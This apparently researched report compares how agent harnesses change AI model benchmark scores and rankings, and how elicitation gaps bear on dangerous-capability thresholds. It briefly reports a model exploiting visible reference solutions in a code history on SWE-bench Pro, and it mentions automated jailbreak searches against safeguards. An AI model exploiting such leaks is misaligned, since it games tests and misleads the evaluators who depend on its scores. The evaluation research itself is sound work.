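| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

GLM-5.1 is almost exactly average among these models, so without an interaction it would score about 63.2% in the full harness. It scored 65.5%, so the interaction for that pairing is +2.3 points. Repeating this for all nine pairings, then squaring and averaging the effects, gives a model part of 0.6 squared percentage points, an interaction part of 1.8 and a harness part of 16.7, which is 88% of the total.

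However, the harness part doesn't affect the order of the models, because $b_H$ cancels out of the gap between any two models that share a harness. GPT-5.4's average is 0.8 points above GLM-5.1's. In the minimal harness, the interaction adds 1.7 points to that lead, bringing it to 2.5. In the full harness, the interaction subtracts 2.8 points, so GPT-5.4 ends up 2.0 points behind.

Only the interaction between model and harness can change a ranking, but it doesn't always do so. If it favours the model that is already ahead, the gap widens and the order stays the same.

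### What the 7.8-to-1 ratio measures

Zhang and colleagues summarise their grid with a ratio of harness variance to model variance, which comes to 7.8. For the first figure, they take the variance of each model's scores across the harnesses and average the results, which gives 18.48. For the second, they take the variance across models within each harness and average again, which gives 2.37. Both averages contain the interaction:

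$$\frac{16.67 + 1.81}{0.56 + 1.81} = 7.8$$

Because the harness part makes up most of the numerator, the ratio can change greatly while every ranking stays the same. If the full harness had given each model another 20 points, the ratio would rise to about 74, but the order of the models would not change in any of the three harnesses. If we instead shift the scores so that all three harnesses have the same average, the ratio falls to 0.76 and all six reversals remain.

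The same problem affects some of their evidence from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code. But if the other five models also gained 9.5 points from the move, the ranking wouldn't change.

The ratio is still useful to a developer deciding what to work on. In this grid, moving from the minimal to the full harness added between 8.5 and 13 points, while changing the model within a harness changed the score by at most 5. To judge how stable the rankings are, it is better to compare the interaction part (1.8) with the model part (0.6). By that measure, the order of these three models is very unstable if the interaction is real.

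### Are the six reversals real?

Zhang and colleagues count six reversals out of nine comparisons (three pairs of models across three pairs of harnesses). Six is the maximum, because any two models can be in only two possible orders, so at least two of the three harnesses must rank them in the same order.

Chance alone would also often produce this result. If the three models were equally good and luck decided their order in each harness, there would be 4.5 reversals on average, and all six would occur in 17 cases out of 36.

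Three of the six reversals depend on a margin of half a percentage point, or one result out of 200. Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by that much in the improved harness, which produces two of the reversals. The third depends on GLM-5.1's equally small lead over Kimi in the minimal harness. Both pairs tied in the first of the two runs, which had only three reversals, while the second run had all six.

The other three reversals have margins of 2 to 5 points, and how far to trust them depends on how noisy the runs were. In Ben Sghaier and colleagues' tests of Qwen Code, two runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, so two totals out of 100 would typically differ by $\sqrt{12.3}$, or about 3.5 tasks. With that much noise, each score in the grid would have a variance of about 3.1 squared points. In a three-by-three grid, four ninths of this noise ends up in the interaction part and two ninths in the model part:

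$$3.1 \times \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 1.4 \qquad\qquad 3.1 \times \tfrac{2}{9} \approx 0.7$$

Chance alone would then account for most of the measured interaction and more than the whole model part, but less than 5% of the harness part.

But the two runs agree much more closely than that, differing by at most one task in each of the nine pairings. If the noise between runs is really this small, rerunning the same tasks would reproduce the larger reversals.

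Both runs used the same 100 tasks, so the reversals might not appear on others. If two models get different results on 15 of the 100 tasks, which is plausible for models this close, the lead of one over the other has a standard error of about 3.9 points. Only one lead in the grid is larger than that, GLM-5.1's 5 points over Kimi in the full harness. The experiment shows convincingly that a fuller harness raised the scores of all three models, but it provides only weak evidence about which model is best in each harness.

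### Two studies in which the order mostly held

Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran three times in Terminus-2 and three times in its developer's own agent (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). They fitted a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark. The estimated model effects spanned 45.1 percentage points, 5.2 times the 8.7-point span of the harness effects.

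This ratio doesn't measure the interaction either. Codex ran only OpenAI's models and Claude Code only Anthropic's, so the data can't separate the general quality of a developer's agent from how well it suits that developer's models. The range of model effects also depends on which models are tested. These eight included GPT-5-nano, a small model, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Adding an even weaker model would have raised the ratio without making the order of the best models any more certain.

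Their second experiment tests rankings directly, using Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks that they selected from 29 of the benchmarks. Nine models attempted each task once in Terminus-2 and once in another agent, which was Codex for GPT-5.5, Gemini CLI for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code for the rest. The top five models came in the same order both times. MiniMax M3 moved from eighth place to sixth, but it did so by solving only two more tasks, five instead of three.

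The effect of the harness still seemed to depend on the model. GPT-5.5 solved 16 tasks in Terminus-2 and 23 in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 13 in Terminus-2 and 17 in Claude Code. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse in Claude Code than in Terminus-2. The change of harness mostly helped models that were already ahead, so it widened the gaps at the top without changing the order.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested much longer tasks, giving agents between 2 and 12 hours to improve a piece of software or a machine-learning model. It scored each result from 0 to 1 relative to the starting version and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code each attempted 36 tasks three times in Claude Code, three times in the open-source harness OpenCode, and three times in the agent made by the model's own developer.

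The three models kept the same order in every setting. In Claude Code, Opus averaged 0.739 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663, a gap of 0.076. Moving GPT-5.5 to Codex raised its score by only 0.019. Kimi had the largest gain, 0.055 in its developer's agent, but still ranked below GPT-5.5.

If the order were random, all three settings would agree on it only about once in 36 times. The true chance is somewhat higher because Claude Code is also Opus's native harness, so two of the settings are the same for that model. The result is fairly good evidence that these three models differ, but it covers only three mature agents, none of which was a minimal harness.

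Li and colleagues also compared the best of each model's three attempts. Those scores changed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, less than the averages did. The harness seems to have affected how reliably a model reached a good solution more than how good its best solution was.

### The same models and harnesses on different tasks

The studies so far differ in their models, harnesses and tasks all at once. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it tests the same four models in the same four harnesses on four benchmarks, with four runs per task. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the harnesses were OpenCode, Codex, PI and DeepAgents, an agent toolkit from LangChain.

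The table below applies the variance split to their average scores. The last column counts how often two models swap order between two harnesses, out of 36 such combinations, leaving out ties. Random orders would produce 18 swaps on average.

| Benchmark | Model part | Harness part | Interaction part | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (customer services) | 61 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 29 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
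| SWE-bench-45 (software problems) | 63 | 62 | 60 | 9 |
| LOCA-Bench (planning with a long context) | 36 | 254 | 88 | 17 |

On VitaBench, the harness hardly mattered and the ranking was fairly stable. On LOCA-Bench, the ranking in one harness barely predicted the ranking in another. MiniMax, for example, scored 87.0% in Codex and 12.7% in PI. Whether models or harnesses matter more therefore depends on the benchmark, even for a fixed set of models and harnesses.

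The number of reversals rises with the ratio of interaction variance to model variance, as the algebra predicts. In these four cases, it also rises with the harness's part of the variance, so this table alone can't show which of the two is responsible.

Changing the harness can greatly shift the gap between two models even when it is unclear whether their ranking reverses. On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax beat DeepSeek by 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode, while DeepSeek led by 36.1% to 30.6% in Codex. The gap shifted by 36 points, with a standard error of about 7 if we treat the runs as independent, so MiniMax almost certainly does better relative to DeepSeek in OpenCode than in Codex. But DeepSeek's lead in Codex is only about one standard error, so the two models might be level there.

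The rankings reversed much more clearly on ClawMark, another benchmark in the study. It simulates office work over several days, and only three of the models could take part because it includes images. In OpenCode, Kimi scored highest with 70.4 out of 100, narrowly ahead of MiniMax and about 7 points ahead of Qwen. In Codex, Kimi scored 12.0, MiniMax 58.5 and Qwen 61.2.

Kimi's runs in Codex all ended normally and produced output the grader could mark, so a check for crashes would have found nothing wrong. The researchers looked for attempts in which Kimi said in its reasoning that it would take an action, but then replied with neither a tool call nor any visible text. This happened in 40.5% of its attempts in PI, where it also scored about 12, but in only 6.8% of its attempts in Codex. Within each harness, the affected attempts scored almost the same as the others, so the missing actions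 don't explain the low scores.

A model can also fit a harness well on one task and poorly on another. In Codex, Kimi's rate of valid finishes was 17.6 points lower than the averages predicted on SWE-bench-45 and 14.4 points higher than predicted on LOCA-Bench. Averaging the two benchmarks would hide most of this difference.

### Large gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most extreme differences. It compares SWE-agent, a harness designed for software problems, with a generalist harness designed for several benchmarks, using the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

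At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o4-mini tied for first place in SWE-agent with 54% but solved 6% in the generalist harness. Claude Opus 4.1 also scored 54% in SWE-agent but fell only to 42%. OpenAI's models scored 44–54% in SWE-agent and 0–12% in the generalist harness, while the Claude models dropped from 50–54% to 24–46%. Across 12 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the rank correlation between the two harnesses was about 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

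Most of these scores come from single runs, which can be very noisy. The current *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard lists two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in the same harness, with scores of 54% and 68%. A 14-point difference between two models in this table could therefore be chance, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain a 48-point drop when several OpenAI models show similar drops.

The same pattern appeared in web browsing, though it was subtler. Kapoor and colleagues tested models on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 in SeeAct, 42% to 37%, but lost to it in Browser-Use, 32% to 40%. All the Claude models did better in Browser-Use, while GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini did better in SeeAct, though GPT-4.1 didn't. This split by developer is more persuasive than the single reversal, because chance would be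 unlikely to sort the models so neatly by company.

If a model solves half the tasks in one harness and almost none in another, it has probably failed to operate the second harness. A ranking based on the second score would be a poor measure of its ability to fix software.

### Why the studies disagree

The gap between the models' average scores explains much of the disagreement. Suppose the interaction for each pairing of model and harness varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two models' interactions then has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2 points. A model that is 2 points worse on average will still lead in about one harness in three, while one that is 10 points worse will lead in about one in a hundred.

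Zhang and colleagues chose three models because their coding scores on a public leaderboard were within 0.8 points of one another. Shi and colleagues chose models of widely varying strength. Both choices were reasonable, but they made the first study likely to find small model effects and the second likely to find large ones, even if the harnesses behaved identically in both.

The harness variance a study finds also depends on which harnesses it includes. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. Li and colleagues compared working products whose developers had already removed most of the serious faults. Kapoor and colleagues included a harness that some models could barely use. There is no agreed population of harnesses from which to draw a representative sample.

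Even within one grid, removing a harness can make the harness effect smaller and the ranking less stable. When the minimal harness is removed from Zhang and colleagues' grid, the harness part falls from 16.7 to 6.7, but the two remaining harnesses rank the three models in exactly opposite orders.

Whether a ranking survives a change of harness probably depends less on how long the tasks are than on whether they rely on something the harnesses do differently. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks because a long run gives the harness more opportunities to lose information or mishandle an error. But Li and colleagues' tasks lasted for hours, and their ranking held. LOCA-Bench relies heavily on how the harness handles a long history, and all four models did best on it in Codex. In Li and colleagues' study, the harnesses compressed long histories, so even very long runs may not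 have exposed much difference between them.

In a small grid of models and harnesses, noise inflates the interaction between the two and makes equally good models appear to switch ranks. It can also hide a real interaction. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that the harness changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points. Only the largest difference had an uncertainty interval that excluded zero. But 8 points is only four tasks out of 50, so the study could easily have missed an interaction large enough to reorder two similar models.

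The harnesses in that study differed much more in token use, with some using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Each harness also failed in its own way with both models. For example, one tended to run out of time, and another tended to reach its turn limit. Because these shared failures come mainly from the harness, they can increase token use or make the harness unreliable without changing which model ranks first.

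Averaging over many benchmarks reduces noise but also cancels out real interactions between model and harness that point in opposite directions, like Kimi's in Codex. This may be one reason harnesses seem to matter so little in Shi and colleagues' 54-benchmark analysis. A buyer with one kind of work to do could still find that the best model depends on the harness. To find out, an evaluator needs to run the leading models in at least two harnesses on that kind of work, with enough tasks and repeated runs to tell a real reversal in ranking from chance.

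## How much performance does a minimal harness miss?

Published estimates of what a better harness adds range from nothing measurable to more than 30 percentage points. In the most direct test, in February 2026, METR compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex and found no clear difference.

### METR's test

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model with a two-hour horizon would usually succeed at ten-minute tasks and usually fail at two-day tasks.

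METR makes most of these measurements in two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is minimal and runs only the basic agent loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions in parallel, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

Some people doubted METR's results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into tuning their own harnesses for software engineering. METR already had measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex as well. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start subagents to search the code or plan. Both use much more elaborate prompts than METR's harnesses, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

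METR compared the horizons with a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what a coin toss would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

A fuller harness might need more tokens to show its advantage. METR gave each model the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off within that budget, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

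Some of the other limitations could have held the commercial harnesses back. METR's versions of them were "still rough around the edges", and METR thought that prompting the agent not to give up early might help moderately. GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's coding version of GPT-5, might also have done better in Codex than GPT-5 itself, although METR doubted that it would double the horizon.

These products are also designed for users who check in on the work, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

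A finding of no significant difference doesn't rule out a real one, because METR's estimates have wide margins of error. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, put that model's horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. Comparing two harnesses on the same tasks should be more precise than this, but it could still miss a moderate gain. METR also says that its current tasks include relatively few that the latest models can't do, which leaves little room for a better harness to help.

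Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct, METR's minimal harness, and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, its elaborate one. METR therefore compared each model's commercial harness with whichever of its own two was probably better for that model. The Opus 4.5 result is direct evidence of how much a minimal harness misses. The GPT-5 result is less direct because the comparison used Triframe, and Codex might have looked better against ReAct.

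METR had found no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It expected to keep repeating the comparison as new models came out, but does not seem to have published a later one. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are now more than a year old.

### Newer models in simple harnesses

More recent coding results also show small differences. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 45 hard tasks in three harnesses and repeated some runs unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. Opus 5.5 passed 37 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness, and 38 in OpenCode. In three runs in Claude Code, it passed 36, 37 and 36. On a set of 391 tasks, it scored 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, 93.4% in OpenCode and 95.1% in Claude Code. So Opus 5.5 scored at most about two points lower in the minimal harness than in the others.

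But scores above 90% leave little room for a gap. On the harder tasks in *SWE-Nexus* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 37.8% in Claude Code and 29.7% in OpenCode. This shows that the harness can still affect a strong model's score on tasks it usually fails, but both are full harnesses, so the result doesn't measure what a minimal one would miss.

*scBench-Long* (2026) compared the lean harness PI with the model developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, on 21 long tasks in single-cell biology and found mixed results. Given three attempts at each task, Opus 4.8 solved eight tasks at least once in both PI and Claude Code, but it solved six at least twice in Claude Code and three in PI. GPT-5.4 solved six tasks at least once in PI and one in Codex. With so few tasks, chance could explain much of these differences.

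### The gain from choosing a harness for each model

An evaluator could also keep a common harness for some purposes and use the best available one for each model when performance matters. *Harness-Bench* estimates the gain from choosing a harness for each model. It ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or repairing a code repository. A program checks the several parts of each task separately. A run gets partial credit for the parts that pass and counts as fully complete only if every part passes and the agent has broken no safety rule.

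The researchers compared using one harness for all ten models with choosing a harness separately for each model. They divided the tasks into five groups, chose the harnesses using four groups and scored those choices on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been used for scoring. They kept tasks with the same grading template in the same group so that the choices weren't scored on near-copies of the tasks used to make them.

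Choosing a template for each model raised full completion on the held-out tasks by 2.53 to 2.73 percentage points, depending on how the researchers defined a shared template. Mean scores changed by no more than 0.14 points in either direction.

Held-out gain is the right measure because the highest of seven noisy scores is usually partly luck, which doesn't carry over to new tasks. The published scores show how much this matters. OpenCode is the best single harness over all 274 tasks, on both measures. The middle column below gives the gain over OpenCode if we pick each model's best harness after seeing its results on those same tasks:

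| | Gain on the tasks used for choosing | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full completion | 3.0 points | 2.5 to 2.7 points |
| Mean score | 1.1 points | −0.1 to 0.1 points |

The middle column shows mean scores rising by about a point, but nearly all of that gain disappears on new tasks. Most of the gain in full completion remains. The gain in full completion was positive in all 20 repetitions of the procedure. However, the repetitions reused the same runs, and each pairing of model and harness had only one run per task.

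The gain averages 2.5 to 2.7 points, but it also varies widely between models. GLM-5.3 fully completed 35.8% of the tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best and worst harnesses differed by only 4 points. Models with higher average scores tended to have mean scores that varied less between harnesses, but this pattern didn't hold for full completion.

These figures don't measure the loss from a minimal harness, because all seven harnesses are working products. The baseline is the harness that did best across the ten models, so an evaluator who picked a worse common harness would miss more performance.

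### Larger gaps, checked at their sources

#### SWE-bench Pro

The often-cited gap for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro is hard to confirm. In the comparison that Zhang and colleagues use, the model scored 45.9% in a shared harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard supports the first figure, listing Opus 4.5 at 45.89%, plus or minus 3.60, but doesn't include the second. In a list of developers' own scores published by Morph (2026), a company that sells coding tools, 55.4% is the score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max. The 9.5-point gap may be real, but it is weak evidence without a source for the higher score.

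Scale marks the models it ran in mini-SWE-agent, and Opus 4.5 isn't one of them. Its score seems to come from the older, more elaborate SWE-agent, so the gap wouldn't show how much a minimal harness misses anyway.

Morph also reports that GPT-5.2 Codex scored 41.0% in Scale's harness and 56.4% in its developer's own, a gap of 15.4 points. The harness may not explain the whole gap, because a developer can also choose a different reasoning effort or token budget.

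#### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested models on it in a common harness called CORE-Agent, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. The team checked and confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

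| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |

Opus 4.5's score later rose to 95%, but the last 17 points came from corrections to the grading. The team accepted eight answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected and removed one task that nobody could reproduce any more. The harness gap is therefore 36 points, the difference between 42% and 78% under the old grading.

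The older Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by 9 points in CORE-Agent but lost to it by more than 30 in Claude Code. The team suggested that the Claude 4.5 models might be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The tuning of the 4.5 models can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier Sonnet 4 also gained 14 points from switching to Claude Code.

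CORE-Agent isn't minimal either. The team built it on smolagents, the framework with the long prompt and planning procedure described earlier. The result shows how badly an elaborate shared harness can suit a model. A bare loop might have scored closer to Claude Code.

#### GAIA

In June 2026, Starace compared three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The first harness was a ReAct loop. In the second, the model served as planner, actor and rater. In the third, the model had to write a complete plan before using any tools. Five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions, three times each.

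The largest gap was 28 points. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness, excluding runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Neither gap is clearly right, because the fault mostly affected the two structured harnesses. Counting the affected runs as wrong lowers those harnesses' scores unfairly, but excluding them may remove more hard questions from those harnesses than from ReAct.

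The ReAct harness also had different tools from the two structured harnesses, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. The structured harnesses shared a set of tools, and their estimated benefits to Opus 4.7 were almost equal, even though they organised the work very differently. This suggests that much of the gap may come from the tools. Starace had also switched reasoning off for every model, and a planning step may help more when a model can't reason privately first.

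The gaps on the harder questions were 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. The most capable Claude model gained the most on these questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness.

#### Automated search on Terminal-Bench 2

In the case mentioned earlier, GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% after an automated procedure rewrote its harness. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from a harness with a single shell tool. In each round, the model attempted all 89 tasks, a second agent analysed the successes and failures, and a third edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The next round tested the predictions, and the procedure undid edits that hadn't worked. Ten rounds took about 32 hours.

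GPT-5.4 started at 69.7% in a minimal harness with only a shell. That was about two points below its score in Codex, OpenAI's own harness (71.9%), but above its scores in Terminus-2 (62.9%) and OpenCode (47.2%).

The search tuned the harness on the same 89 tasks used for the final score, and Lin and colleagues reported the best harness from the ten rounds. When they ran that harness unchanged on SWE-bench Verified, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500, though token use fell by 12%. The harness also raised the scores of three models from other developers by 5 to 10 points, but on the same 89 tasks. The gains therefore weren't limited to GPT-5.4, but they may be specific to Terminal-Bench. One of the most useful additions was a memory file of 12 lessons drawn from earlier attempts.

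*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on tasks that were not used in its search. The study used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, with 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. The average score of three models was 63.2% both before and after the search.

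Their search was weaker than the original because it had a budget of five attempts instead of ten rounds, and they had switched off a component that collected ideas from outside sources. Even on the tasks it was tuned on, it raised GPT-5.4's score by only 2.7 points. With 34 test tasks, they could also have missed a real gain of a few points. Still, their test and the SWE-bench result together suggest that most of the 7.3 points would not carry over to new work.

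The same search method may help more where the starting harness is poor or the tasks depend heavily on the harness. *StarHarness* (2026) reports that a search raised GPT-5.4's score on ITBench, which covers IT operations, from 40% to 75%, while the cost per task fell by 17%. The gain of 14 tasks out of 40 is too large to be due to chance. But the score covers the whole benchmark, so it probably includes tasks used in the search.

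### Which gains count as elicitation?

A score can rise because the new harness fixes a defect, suits the model better, lets the agent use more compute, or is tuned to the benchmark. The elicitation gap, as defined earlier, covers only what a model could gain within the same rules and budget.

Fixing a defect in the harness can reveal ability the model already had. *Harness-Bench* found that Nanobot sometimes replaced a tool's output with a notice about compaction before the output reached the model. This happened in 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one of them, the model kept rereading small pieces of the source code and didn't make its first edit until request 46. A model can't show what it can do if it never receives the results of its commands.

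Fixing the grader doesn't count as elicitation, because the agent's work stays the same. Besides the CORE-Bench corrections, METR had to rescore some runs because its code had rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks. Such corrections should apply to scores from every harness.

A minimal harness can also miss performance because it fits a model poorly. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 points in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, the largest gap in *Harness-Bench*'s general tasks. In 261 inspected runs in Goose, it made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist there, 68 of them to `read` or `read_file`. OpenCode has a reading tool, while in Goose models have to read text files through the shell, which the other models managed to do. Giving Qwen a reading tool adds no information about the tasks. The 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 is also mostly a matter of fit, since it came from context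 management that OpenAI's models normally have.

Extra compute is harder to classify. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did notably better in their developers' own harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent. At the same reasoning effort, the models also explored, searched and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much in those harnesses. In the Vals AI tests described earlier, the developers' harnesses did worse than mini-SWE-agent and cost much less to run. In both cases the harness that did more work scored higher, so the amount of work may matter more than the harness's features.

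If a harness gets a model to use more of the budget it already had, the gain is elicitation. If the evaluator raises the budget, the minimal harness should get the same increase before the difference is credited to the harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues made this kind of comparison with three models on Terminal-Bench. Each model attempted every task five times in the original minimal harness, then picked the attempt it judged best without seeing the tests. The average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Spending a similar budget on rewriting the harness gave 67.4%.

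That comparison slightly understates the benefit of rewriting the harness, because an evaluator can run the search once and reuse the result, while making five attempts takes five times as much computation on every new task. The outcome also depends on the benchmark. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its own harness during each game raised its score from 43.3% to 77.5%. The model wrote tools such as one that compares successive screens. Since it had the same limit on actions and no human help, the gain shows what the model can do when the harness allows it.

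More spending doesn't reliably buy a better result. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw but fully completed fewer tasks (24.8% compared with 31.0%). In Starace's study, the ReAct loop made the most tool calls on the harder questions, averaging 22 compared with 9 and 6 for the others, and still did worst for several models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard where one harness matched another's accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. A harness that performs poorly at $1 per task may therefore catch up at $10.

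Tuning to the benchmark counts only to the extent that the gain carries over to new tasks of the same kind. A lesson such as "check that the output file exists before finishing" would probably carry over, but a lesson about the quirks of one task or a discovered answer would not. Morph describes a report that mini-SWE-agent had left the full change history of the code visible on SWE-bench Pro. This history contains the reference solutions, and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited it in 21% of the 100 tasks tested. Hiding the history would lower the model's score but make the score a better measure of how well the model can write the fix itself.

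## When does an evaluation need a model's best performance?

An elicitation gap has little effect on a ranking if every model loses about the same amount, because the harness effect $b_H$ cancels out of the difference between two scores. Starace cites Ndzomga's study of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable.

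Some safety tests compare a model with a fixed level instead of with other models. AI developers define dangerous-capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and they plan stronger safeguards for models that reach them. In these tests, $b_H$ doesn't cancel. If the harness lowers the model's score by 8 points, the model looks 8 points further from the threshold than it is, and the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs.

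Overestimating a model's abilities can also cause problems. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an account of that model family's safety testing, that its new cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and that they can get in the way of legitimate users. A developer that overestimates a model inconveniences these users needlessly, but it can relax the safeguards later, whereas it can't undo an attack made possible by a model it wrongly cleared.

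Tests of the safeguards themselves need the attacker's best performance. A safeguard that blocks a weak attack may still fail against a strong one, so OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

When testing how a model usually behaves, the evaluator wants typical conditions rather than the model's best performance. The harness may also matter less in these tests. According to Starace, Gringras ran 62,808 trials on safety benchmarks and found that the scaffold had only small effects when the question format stayed the same.

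### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model scores 44% in the common harness, but better harnesses have raised other models' scores on similar tasks by up to 10 points.

The model's best score could then be anywhere from 44% to 54%, so the test doesn't rule out that it has reached the threshold. It doesn't show that the model has reached it either. The developer can deal with this by adding a safety margin $m$ to the measured score $s$ and clearing the model only if the total is still below the threshold $T$:

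$$s + m < T$$

With a margin of 10 points, the developer clears the model only if it scores below 40%. At 44%, the developer treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

The size of the margin should depend on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points. A model that scores 44% is over the threshold if its gap is more than 6 points, which has a probability of 40%. If wrongly clearing a model is $r$ times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the developer minimises the expected harm by adding safeguards whenever that probability exceeds $1/(1+r)$:

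| Harm of wrongly clearing a model, relative to needless safeguards | Add safeguards if the probability exceeds | Add safeguards if the score exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 45% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 41% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 40.1% |

If the two errors were equally bad, the developer would clear the model at 44%. The developer adds safeguards because one error is worse than the other, and as that difference grows, the right margin approaches the largest plausible gap.

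This calculation ignores sampling error. With 200 tasks, a score of 44% has a standard error of 3.5 points. A developer that also wanted 95% confidence about the common-harness score would need a result of about 34% to clear the model. The next gap may also be larger than any seen so far, especially if the earlier models were weaker or the evaluators put little work into their harnesses.

Better elicitation can reduce the margin by replacing an assumption about the gap with a measurement. Suppose tuning the harness raises the score only to 45%, and the evaluators have good reason to think that better elicitation would add at most 3 more points. The highest plausible score is then 48%, so the developer can clear a model that it couldn't clear at 44%. If tuning brings the score to 52% instead, the model has reached the threshold on this test.

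### What the frameworks require

#### Anthropic

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, included rules to use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer in scale. Anthropic replaced these rules in October 2024 because specific methods could become outdated and the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to determine a precise buffer, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

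In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also describes a lapse it disclosed in October 2024. Some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or using the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but these techniques are well known and take little effort, so leaving them out shows how easily a test can miss a model's best performance.

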